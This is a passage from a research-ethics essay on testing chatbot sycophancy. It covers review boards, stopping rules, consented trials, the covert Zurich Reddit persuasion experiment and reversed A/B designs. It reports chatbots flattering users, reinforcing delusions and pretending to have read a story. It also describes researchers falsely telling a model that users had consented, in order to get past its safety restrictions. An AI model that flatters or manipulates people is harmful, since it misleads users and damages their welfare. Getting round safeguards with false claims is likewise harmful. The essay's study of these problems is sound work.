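But a company that suspects its chatbot of doing this can make it less sycophantic without waiting for statistical proof. The Common Rule requires researchers not to expose people to unnecessary risk, so the board should ask what decision depends on the result. If the company would reduce the flattery anyway, it has little reason to put 80 people in danger.

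Under the rule, a board isn't supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as a risk of the research. A board following it might also overlook the danger that the company will use the results to design flattery that keeps people subscribing. A funder or a monitoring group could instead make the company agree in advance on how it will use the findings.

### What each safeguard costs in evidence

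Excluding minors and people at risk is the most obvious safeguard, but it is hard to do well. Mills Rodrigo cites a study of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, in which 13.1 percent consulted AI for mental health advice. The figure was 22.2 percent among those aged 18 to 21, so a test limited to adults would still include many people seeking help. Mills Rodrigo also quotes the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, who thinks people often start using a chatbot for something else and drift into asking about their lives. This is another reason to keep watching for signs of crisis during the test.

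Exclusion makes the average participant safer, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the total harm. If exclusion halved the rate of flagged users to 0.035 percent, and sycophancy still raised that rate by a fifth, the company would need twice as many participants to detect the increase and would again expect about 80 extra cases.

The company can avoid this by measuring something milder and more common than severe harm, such as whether people get a second opinion before a big decision, and treating signs of psychosis only as a reason to stop. Under the same assumptions, a welfare survey with 80,000 people in each arm would add about 11 flagged users, or about six if exclusion halved the rate. The company would learn little about rare harms, though, and it couldn't claim that the test had ruled them out.

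Limiting exposure to the flattering version, for example to one week or to short conversations, has a similar drawback. Many of the reported crises followed weeks or months of heavy use, and OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can degrade in long conversations. If the added risk grows in proportion to the time people spend with the model, cutting a test from four weeks to one cuts each person's added risk to a quarter. But detecting the smaller effect takes 16 times as many people, so the total harm is four times as great. A board would probably still prefer the shorter test, because its first duty is to protect each participant, but it should expect that test to miss slow effects.

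A stopping rule sets out in advance when researchers will end a test early. To apply it, they compare the groups before all the data are in, and each of these interim looks adds to the risk of a false positive. If there is no real difference between the groups, researchers who look five times and stop whenever the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors will wrongly find one about 14 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent with a single look.

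Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at early looks. Under one common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a test with five looks stops at the first look only if the gap between the arms is more than about 4.6 standard errors. In the example with 570,000 users per arm, the first look would come when each arm had 114,000 users. If 80 users in the ordinary arm had been flagged by then, the test would stop only if at least 149 had been flagged in the sycophantic arm.

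That standard is far too demanding when the gap represents harm. A board could stop the test when the gap reaches two standard errors, or about 107 flagged users against 80. It would then sometimes stop a harmless test by chance. Tests that stop early also tend to exaggerate the effect, because they are most likely to stop when chance has widened the gap. These drawbacks seem acceptable, since the company can run another test but can't undo a psychosis.

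Even with this lower threshold, the first look would detect a 20% increase only about one time in five. It would almost certainly detect a doubling, but by then about 80 extra people would have been flagged. The company should therefore start with a much smaller group of about 34,000 users per arm. That is enough to detect a doubling, with an expected 24 extra cases, and the company could enrol more people only if it found no sign of one.

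Statistical monitoring doesn't help with a single disaster, such as a participant dying after the chatbot encouraged her to stop her medication. In that case, nobody should wait for the next scheduled analysis. The Common Rule lets a board suspend research associated with "unexpected serious harm". Some harm is expected in a sycophancy test, so the board should list beforehand the events that would halt the test immediately.

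Someone also has to monitor the results, and it shouldn't be the team that wants to launch the model. In drug trials, an independent monitoring board often does this, and its members see the results for each arm while the researchers don't. The Common Rule requires a plan for monitoring safety where appropriate, but it doesn't specify who should do the monitoring. It also generally requires the IRB to review riskier studies at least once a year, but a four-week test could be over before the first of those reviews.

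Independent monitoring barely weakens the evidence and may strengthen it, because managers can't end the test as soon as the ratings look good. Its main drawback is the loss of privacy, since clinicians would sometimes have to read people's conversations to find out what had happened. If the monitors discover something serious, they may also have to tell participants, because people who have agreed to a study should, where appropriate, hear about new findings that might change their minds about continuing. Once told, participants won't react to the chatbot as they did before.

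The company must also decide when to debrief people. If it does so immediately, they can reconsider the chatbot's advice, but a survey several months later will underestimate how much harm the flattery would otherwise have done. Waiting until after the survey gives the company better data but leaves people relying on advice the company knows is bad. A board should insist on immediate debriefing and accept the weaker long-term evidence.

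Follow-up care is expensive because the company can't tell which cases the chatbot caused. In the example, it would have to offer help to all of the nearly 900 flagged users across both arms, even though the chatbot caused only about 80 of the cases. Successful care would reduce the most serious harm in both arms, which might narrow the difference the researchers hoped to measure. For research above minimal risk, the Common Rule also requires the consent form to explain whether compensation or treatment is available to anyone injured, and the liability limits in chatbot companies' terms of service would be a poor way to meet that requirement.

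### Review boards inside companies

Most chatbot companies don't need an IRB's approval, so a board inside the company may be the only one that considers a sycophancy test. The law professor Ryan Calo proposed such boards in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), a year before the Facebook controversy. He thought a university-style IRB wouldn't suit companies, which have to work quickly and protect trade secrets. Instead, regulators or the industry would commission ethical principles, and each company that studied consumers on a large scale would form a small committee of employees with different training, such as law and engineering.

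The committee would follow rules written in advance. It could quickly approve projects clearly intended to benefit consumers, but it would look harder at, say, a study of how many commercials cinema audiences will sit through before they demand a refund. Calo suggested that the FTC might give some legal protection to companies with sufficiently strong and open boards. Later, in a comment reprinted in Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, he said Facebook would have fared better with such a board because it would have had established criteria and a record of when and why it approved the experiment.

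Calo admitted that companies would find many ways to game the system, but a sycophantic model might pass review without any gaming. OpenAI's engineers presumably meant the April 2025 update to benefit users, so a committee that looked only at intentions could have approved it quickly. The committee would do better to ask whether anyone in the company had raised a concern about the model and what the test would measure besides users' approval.

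The review panel that Facebook announced in 2014 was something like Calo's board. According to Schroepfer's *Research at Facebook*, it included senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy and policy staff. In the process described in Jackman's *Research review at Facebook* (2016), anyone who wanted to do research first had to propose it to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve ordinary product tests, such as changing the colour of a button. Proposals about particular groups of people, or about deeply personal topics, went to five experts in research, ethics, law and policy, who all had to agree before the research could start.

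This partly answers Meyer's doubts about the reviewers' training, but Jackman doesn't explain when Facebook would require informed consent or whether researchers could appeal a rejection.

Facebook's process was stricter than an IRB's in one respect, since an IRB can approve a study by majority vote. But every IRB must include someone with no other connection to the institution, and members with a conflict of interest can't take part in the review. Facebook often consulted outside experts, though Jackman doesn't mention giving any of them a vote. Facebook's reviewers also counted benefits to the company. Under the Common Rule, a board weighs the risks against the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce, so a company's profits don't count.

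A deliberate exposure test, if described honestly, would probably have gone to the five experts, because people discuss personal matters with chatbots. A test of a flagged candidate model might not have, since a research lead could easily have treated it as a minor product change if a product manager described the new model as "warmer". The process would work better if any unresolved safety concern automatically sent a test to the full group, whatever its topic.

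### What outsiders can see

AI companies now publish much about how their models respond to people in distress. OpenAI now also reports tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion or mania, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic because it chose difficult cases. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 percent for an earlier model. Outsiders can check some of this. For example, the nonprofit lab Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

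Anyone can test a chatbot's replies by talking to it, but only the company can see what happened to two randomly chosen groups of users. The results it publishes from such comparisons may cover only which replies users preferred. When OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually, it reported "no meaningful user preference" between replies with and without them.

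In 2025, Georgetown Law published questions for AI companies, some of which would help outsiders judge how a company reviews its experiments. These include which independent groups can examine a company's systems for sycophancy before release, which executive is responsible for the problem, and whether that executive's pay depends on user growth. A company with a serious review board should be able to answer all three.

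Outside evaluators might eventually get a closer look at tests on users. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to working with embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who only examine a finished model would miss a sycophancy test. To protect the people in it, they would need to know about the test before the company enrolled anyone, see the results for each arm as they came in, and be able to reach someone who could stop it.

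## What consented trials and covert experiments have found

A company that wants a board to waive consent for a sycophancy test has to argue that it couldn't learn the same thing from volunteers. Researchers have run enough consented and covert experiments to check that argument. Several teams have given volunteers flattering chatbots for periods ranging from a few minutes to three weeks. One team secretly used AI to change people's opinions on Reddit, and others have studied AI persuasion in people who knew they were in an experiment.

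### A single conversation

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 804 people each read about a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the writer and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum users. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were after sycophantic replies than after non-sycophantic ones.

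| Outcome | Reading about a dispute | Discussing a conflict of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Willingness to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

*Science* published a longer version in 2026, with 2,405 participants in three experiments. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that in the added experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Flattery influenced people just as much when they were told it came from an AI. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received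 sycophantic ones.

All the participants had consented, and those in the live conversations learned in a debriefing afterwards that the researchers had assigned the AI's opinion and that it wasn't a real judgment of their behaviour. This explanation matters to someone who has just heard that she treated a friend well or badly.

These results have two weaknesses. The researchers recorded people's intentions within minutes of the conversation and didn't check whether anyone later apologised. In the live experiment, the other model criticised the user's actions instead of staying neutral, so the 25 percent gap is the difference between the effects of a flattering model and a critical one. A neutral model's result might have fallen anywhere between the two.

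*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one rather than a critical one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic model didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone isn't the same as refusing to make up, but it suggests that the critical model may have caused part of the effect they found.

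Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, told two to be sycophantic to different degrees, and gave the fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first still ended up with the right answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the version with no special instructions and 9 percent for the most sycophantic version.

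In a study by Naveed and Fain, 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and liked the objective version of the model least. On five-point scales, they rated it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and their average satisfaction was 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model. The sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users a good deal. A company may therefore gain little approval by adding more flattery to an agreeable model, but could lose a lot by removing it. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or the way it expressed it.

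The studies found little sign of harm. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with the model's feedback. The final quality of the emails hardly differed between versions of the model, and the uncertainty ranges allow for differences of only about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 5. In the discussions, how often people changed their opinions also didn't differ significantly between versions.

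Participants had consented, and an IRB had approved both studies. To keep the sycophantic versions from influencing people's views, Naveed and Fain limited the discussions to topics they considered harmless and built the interface to block others. This precaution also makes the absence of harm less informative, because flattery about an email complaining of the wrong headphones is unlikely to cause serious harm.

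### Trials that lasted weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues' main trial comes much closer to the test a company would want. Early in 2026, they assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long, on topics they chose from a list of 16. The researchers built the topics around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical praise for these could do real damage. GPT-4o tends to flatter by default, so they made the neutral version by adding a second step that removed validating language from its replies.

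People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood, found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it than people who used the neutral one. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral arm, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They saw other people just as much. Both arms preferred friends and family to the chatbot for personal advice, but the preference was weaker in the sycophantic arm.

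A company's A/B test for approval-seeking would look for higher approval combined with lower welfare. The evidence for lower welfare is weaker than the evidence for higher approval. Of the four main outcomes the researchers chose in advance, only the preference for advice from AI or humans clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral arms. The sycophantic version didn't significantly affect how well participants felt understood by other people, how open they were to being wrong, or how highly they thought of themselves. Satisfaction with other people was an exploratory measure, though preregistered. General emotional well-being didn't differ either, although people felt better after individual conversations with the sycophantic version.

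The trial could also have missed smaller effects. By the usual rule, a trial with about 340 people per arm can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.22 standard deviations, although repeated surveys lower that threshold somewhat.

Even so, the trial weakens the argument for secrecy. The welfare survey described earlier needed 40,000 completed responses per arm to detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting an effect ten times as large takes a hundredth as many people, and a university can recruit 400 volunteers per arm. A company needs very large samples only if the average effect is tiny or the harm is rare.

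Stanford's IRB approved the trial, and participants consented without knowing which version they would get. About 84 percent of those given a chatbot finished all 12 conversations. At the end, they could describe their chatbot, and they rated the sycophantic version as more validating and less challenging than the others. Noticing the validation apparently did not put them off, which is some evidence against the worry that people stop liking flattery once they recognize it. However, noticing that a chatbot is supportive is different from learning that engineers told it to be.

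In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length, in which they randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or impersonal conversations. The participants consented, and an IRB approved the trial. It didn't vary sycophancy, so it can't show the effects of flattery, but it measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. OpenAI could measure the same outcomes in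 a trial that did vary sycophancy.

Later papers give conflicting accounts of the trial's results. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), voice mode and conversation type influenced dependence and problematic use. The trial's paper has gone through more than one version, which may explain the conflict. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more also tended to be lonelier and more dependent, but this correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

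### Consent on a social network

The 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram show that companies can seek consent for experiments on products with millions of users, though companies sometimes treat consent as workable only with a few hundred paid volunteers. Meta, then called Facebook, changed what people saw in their feeds to find out how it affected them, as it had in the emotional contagion experiment eight years earlier, but this time it asked them first. It invited adult users in the United States through messages in their feeds and expected between 200,000 and 400,000 to join. Outside academics and company scientists led the research jointly.

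Andrew Guess and colleagues described one of the experiments in *Science* in 2023. For three months, some of the roughly 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in the study saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by the algorithm. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. In another experiment, which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues published in *Nature*, the company showed some users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources, again with no detectable effect on attitudes. In a third, people were paid to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election.

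Participants agreed to have their experience changed, and researchers could still compare randomly assigned groups. The company's logs also recorded how much time people spent on the site, so the studies measured behaviour as well as survey answers. A chatbot company could do the same with conversations and return visits.

The project had three problems that consent didn't solve. Its outside observer, Michael Wagner, called the arrangement "independence by permission" because Meta's staff controlled the data and decided what was possible. Other researchers later pointed out that Facebook had adopted emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the control group didn't see Facebook's usual feed. A covert experiment would have avoided only the third problem, which was that the people who joined may have differed from those who ignored the invitation. The researchers tried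 to correct for this by weighting.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, without asking anyone for consent. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. The researchers posted AI-written comments there from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people.

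Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the method. Software first removed posts that required information from after 2023 to answer, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a model trained on past delta-winning comments imitated the forum's style. For each post, software produced 16 candidate replies, chose the best through a knockout tournament, and usually posted it within about 15 minutes.

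The accounts used invented identities. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another gave opinions about racism "as a Black man", as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Others posed as a trauma counsellor, a former surrogate mother, and doctors, lawyers and veterans.

The researchers said they had read every comment before posting to make sure it wasn't harmful. Their standard for harm is unclear, since they let through the invented account of rape and, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, an argument for killing people born with severe disabilities.

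The team also lied to the AI when instructing it to guess people's personal details. They told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it shouldn't worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* says the purpose was to get around the models' safety restrictions. If so, the researchers knew that the lack of consent mattered enough to be an obstacle.

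Unlike in the Facebook case, a university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice wasn't binding, and the team went ahead even though the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The moderators add in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the researchers switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorized to personalized ones without consulting it again.

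The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data, and the moderators told the forum's users in April 2025. The moderators listed 13 accounts and left the comments visible so that people could look up what had happened to them. Reddit had already removed some of the other accounts, which made it harder for users who had argued with those accounts to find out.

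The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said that people on the forum ask to have their views challenged, and that revealing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. After investigating, the committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it judged the risks to be minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their value.

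The defence has some force, because someone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has accepted the risk of losing an argument, and people with worse motives than the researchers' can run such accounts too. But she hasn't agreed to weigh testimony from a rape survivor who doesn't exist. If that testimony changes her mind, she has relied on evidence the researchers made up, which fits the definition of manipulation much better than a good argument from an AI would.

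Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, raises a simpler objection in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She argues that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about its risks even when the risks are low.

Some of the harm fell on the forum as a whole, which an assessment of risk to each participant leaves out. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" If they don't, she added, the forum may no longer serve its purpose.

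Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also permanently stopped using the data.

### What the secrecy revealed

The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it excluded posts that were later deleted. More than half of the exposure therefore produced no usable data. Comments won a delta on 17 percent of posts in the generic condition, 18 percent in the personalized one and 9 percent in the one that imitated the forum's style. In its draft, the team compared these figures with just under 3 percent for comments by humans and concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive.

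That comparison isn't randomized. The human figure covers whatever replies people wrote, including careless ones, while each AI comment was picked over 15 others. The draft partly addresses this by ranking the AI against individual users. The generic version did better than about 96 percent of the forum's most successful debaters, but those people still chose which discussions to join and how much effort to put in.

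Random assignment supports comparisons only between the three AI conditions. Profiling people from their posting history, the most intrusive part of the design, made no detectable difference, but the study was too small to detect a modest one. If the conditions were equal in size, each had about 160 posts, and by the usual rule a study of that size can reliably detect only a gap of about 12 percentage points or more.

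A delta also shows only that someone said she had changed her mind, and the researchers couldn't check whether she still thought so a month later. Because the accounts made up personal experiences, nobody can tell whether users gave deltas for the arguments or for the invented experiences. Pursuit adds that some of the users persuaded may have been bots, since so much of the content on Reddit is AI-generated.

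Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked much the same question in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then talked with a randomly assigned partner, either a human or an AI that tried to persuade them or an AI that chatted about something unrelated, and rated the proposal again. To give the human persuaders a good chance, the researchers let elite debaters, including four world champions, choose the topics, paid them for eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

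Compared with the unrelated chat, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, so its effect was about 13 points, nearly three times that of ordinary people and about one and a half times that of the debaters. These ratios aren't directly comparable with Zurich's, which are based on deltas rather than changes in opinion, but they suggest that the AI's lead shrinks when the humans are trying hard.

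Hackenburg and colleagues also investigated why the AI won. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. In the last experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The researchers got all of these results, including the measure of real behaviour, from people who knew they were in a study.

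The Zurich team can fairly reply that these results came a year later. When its experiment began, earlier studies had already found that AI could match or beat people at persuasion, but nobody had run a large field experiment. The covert design also let the team see whether users would suspect on their own that the comments came from an AI, which researchers can't learn from a consented study whose participants know that AI is involved. According to the draft, users never raised that suspicion, though Reddit told Research Live that it had been able to identify most of the accounts.

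The researchers needed secrecy to answer that question, but they didn't need false testimony about being raped or personal profiles. They could also have asked the moderators, who say they are glad to help researchers who approach them first. The moderators say they would have refused this study, which suggests that telling them would have been inconvenient for the researchers without necessarily invalidating the results.

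### What consented trials still miss

A company could still point to real gaps in the consented research on sycophancy. The longest sycophancy trial described here lasted three weeks, and its chatbot kept no memory between conversations. Commercial chatbots can store information about their users for months, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a profile of the user makes them more likely to agree inappropriately. Ibrahim and colleagues may therefore have underestimated the effect of a sycophantic product that has detailed information about its user.

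Both a covert test and a consented test on ChatGPT would include that memory. The gap exists because outside academics built their own chatbots. Longer trials don't require secrecy either. A three-month trial costs more than a three-week one, and some people drop out, but the election studies ran for three months with volunteers. Neither kind of experiment can easily measure the effect of ten years of flattery on a marriage.

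The stakes in consented trials tend to be low, partly because researchers and review boards keep them low. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts, and Naveed and Fain chose harmless topics. In a covert test, some users would be deciding whether to leave a job or stop taking a drug, and the company would learn how flattery affects those decisions. It could also learn this from an opt-in panel of people who used the chatbot in their own lives. Warning panel members would protect them by making them more careful, so the results would miss some of the harm that unwarned users experience.

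It is harder to say how much people change their behavior because they know they are being watched. The Zurich draft argues that paid participants who know this may behave unnaturally, for example by avoiding embarrassing subjects or taking the conversation less seriously than one they had started themselves. But consent doesn't seem to stop flattery from working. Cheng and colleagues' participants knew they were in an experiment about AI and still often called the flattering model fair and objective.

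What researchers tell people about a model can matter more than the fact that they are in a study. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 consenting participants one of six language models and, in two-thirds of cases, a false description of which one it was. Before using the model, people who thought they had a better one rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who thought they had a worse one. Using the model for three tasks narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The description didn't affect the quality of people's work, however, which depended only on the model they actually had.

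This suggests that warning participants distorts measures of approval more than measures of welfare. If a company tells people that their chatbot may be too agreeable, their ratings could shift a good deal while the quality of their work hardly changes. The tasks here were things like writing a message and inventing acronyms, so the result may not hold for advice about a marriage, which a warned user can discount. A company can already get undistorted ratings from its routine tests, but it lacks a measure of how people fare.

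Secrecy makes it harder to measure how a model affects users' relationships. Logs record whether people come back, how long they stay and what they type, but not whether a user has made up with her sister, unless she mentions it. To find out, the company has to ask, and a user who receives a survey about her relationships will wonder why. Ibrahim and colleagues could track people's satisfaction with their friends each week only because they had agreed to answer questions. The Zurich team had no such agreement, so it could only count the deltas that users awarded to comments that changed their views.

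Ibrahim and colleagues paid a bonus for completing all 12 conversations, so their trial can't show whether flattery alone would have kept people coming back. A covert test could measure this. A consented test inside the product could also measure it in volunteers, as the election studies measured time on Facebook. But only a covert test would include people who ignore research invitations, and they may be easier or harder to flatter than volunteers.

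The people missing from these trials include many whom flattery could hurt badly. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that effects were stronger in people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. That is mildly reassuring about the average lonely person, but it is little evidence about someone in the early stages of psychosis, who is unlikely to finish a dozen paid conversations on schedule. A covert test would include such people, and it would need a great many of them to reveal anything about severe harm. The company could learn things this way that it couldn't learn from a consented trial, but it would learn them from people who are in no position to protect themselves and whom it had chosen not to warn.

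## Ways to detect approval-seeking without giving anyone a worse model

Covert tests and recruited trials usually measure the effects of flattery by giving some people more of it. A company can also give people less flattery, study changes it has already made, or examine a model's replies without involving users. Most of these alternatives measure either how a model behaves or how people respond to it, but not both.

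### The reversed test

Suppose a company's chatbot already flatters people, and engineers build a version that flatters them less. The company gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen group, leaves everyone else on the current one, and surveys both groups some weeks later. It can then compare the groups' average approval and welfare, as in a deliberate exposure test, without giving anyone more flattery than they would have had anyway.

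Many chatbots are probably already sycophantic enough for such a test. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment that compared an ordinary prompt with a more sycophantic one. Even with the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 leaned towards agreement and flattery on average across 30 tasks, according to an AI that rated the conversations.

A reversed test can also move fewer people to a different model, because a company can cheaply enlarge the control group. If the control group is k times as large as the group with the new version, the smaller group needs

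n = 8 × variance × (1 + 1/k) / (difference)²

users. With equal groups, k is 1 and this becomes the usual rule with its multiplier of 16. With a control group ten times as large, the company could detect a welfare difference of 0.02 standard deviations with 22,000 completed surveys from people using the new version, instead of 40,000. It would also need 220,000 from the control group, but those people would only have to answer some questions.

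Testing a less sycophantic model could also reduce severe harm. A test that deliberately exposed users to a more sycophantic model, and was large enough to detect a 20 percent rise in users flagged for psychosis or mania, would add about 80 flagged users. If a less sycophantic model lowered the rate by 20 percent, a test of the same size would result in about 80 fewer flagged users.

The early A/B tests of GPT-5 came close to this design, but the models differed in more than flattery. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's main model also gave 44 percent fewer replies containing a major factual error, so any gain in welfare could have come from fewer errors. A cleaner test would remove only the flattery, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

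A reversed test can't measure the effects of more sycophancy than the current model shows. A company would have to extrapolate to predict how a more flattering model would affect users, and harm might not rise in proportion to flattery.

Users may also rate the new version badly because they miss the old one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, brought it back after users protested, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). One Japanese user wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning" (translated in *The GPT-4o Shock*, 2025). Others complained about quality. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who had valued GPT-4o's critiques of fiction and said GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it clearly hadn't.

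A poor rating could therefore mean that users miss being flattered, miss a familiar companion, or have a worse product. Some of their distress may be evidence of a problem with the old model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers users' attachment to a model a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose withdrawing it.

The company could separate these reactions by adding a third group, whose version is as agreeable as the current one but has a different style. Suppose thumbs-up ratings fall from 80 to 76 percent with the less sycophantic version, and to 77 percent with the version that only sounds different. About three of the four lost points would then reflect the change itself rather than the reduced sycophancy. The company could also randomly assign the versions to new users, who have no old model to miss, though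 they may react differently from long-time users.

A company that looks only at approval may be tempted to put the flattery back after a reversed test. After users complained that GPT-5 felt too formal, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier". In the announcement, which a user copied into the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI promised small touches like "Good question" and said that sycophancy hadn't risen in internal tests. That may well be right, since a model can become warmer without becoming more sycophantic, but ratings alone couldn't have shown it.

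A reversed test can also upset people. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, surveyed 43 people in close relationships with chatbots and interviewed 13. Participants found the chatbot companies' changes more disruptive than the influence of friends, online communities or public opinion. The samples were small and people chose to take part, but a company should expect some users to feel the same way. It could tell users they are trying a new version, without saying how it differs, and let them switch back. Anyone who switches back should still count in their original group.

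Nearly all of the company's users are still getting the current model. If the test shows that this model harms people, the company can no longer claim to be uncertain and has to fix it for everyone, even if it loses subscriptions. This gives a company a reason not to run the test. But the result is more useful than that of a deliberate exposure test, because it applies to a product people already use.

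A company that already plans to move all its users to a new model version could randomize the order in which they get it, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. For example, a randomly chosen tenth of users might switch every two weeks, with those still waiting as the control group. Everyone would eventually get the new version unless the results were bad. However, the control group would shrink with each switch and be gone after 18 weeks, so the company couldn't measure effects that took longer to appear.

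### Before and after a release

Companies change their models all the time, and each change lets researchers compare users before and after it. The simplest comparison subtracts one average from the other, but that would mistake an existing trend for an effect. An interrupted time series avoids this mistake by fitting a line to the earlier data and checking whether the later data depart from it:

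y = a + b × t + c × D + d × (t − T) × D

Here y is the outcome on day t, T is the release date, and D is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The estimate of c shows any sudden jump, and the estimate of d shows whether the trend became steeper or shallower.

Lee and colleagues used this method to study a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. They collected 41,867 posts and comments and tracked the forum's daily mood and topics around the release of GPT-5. The method is useful for studying how that community reacted, but much less informative about ordinary ChatGPT users, who don't post there and may not have noticed the change.

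*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) instead used logged conversations to study whether people's ideas become less varied after updates to GPT models. The researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and adjusted for the person, the date, the language and other differences. All six estimates suggested that updates sped up the loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this "moderate support", which seems a little generous, because all six estimates come from the same logs and so don't independently confirm one another.

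The main weakness of these comparisons is that other things change at the same time as the model. For example, most users had the unmodified April 2025 update to GPT-4o only from a Friday to a Sunday night, so comparing those days with the days just before means comparing a weekend with a working week. Earlier weekends would make a better baseline, but three days is still too short for most of the harm that flattery might do to a marriage or a business to appear.

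If OpenAI chose at random which users got the earlier version back first, its day-long rollback was an accidental experiment in which similar groups of users had different models at the same time. The company could look for such experiments in its logs after any staggered release.

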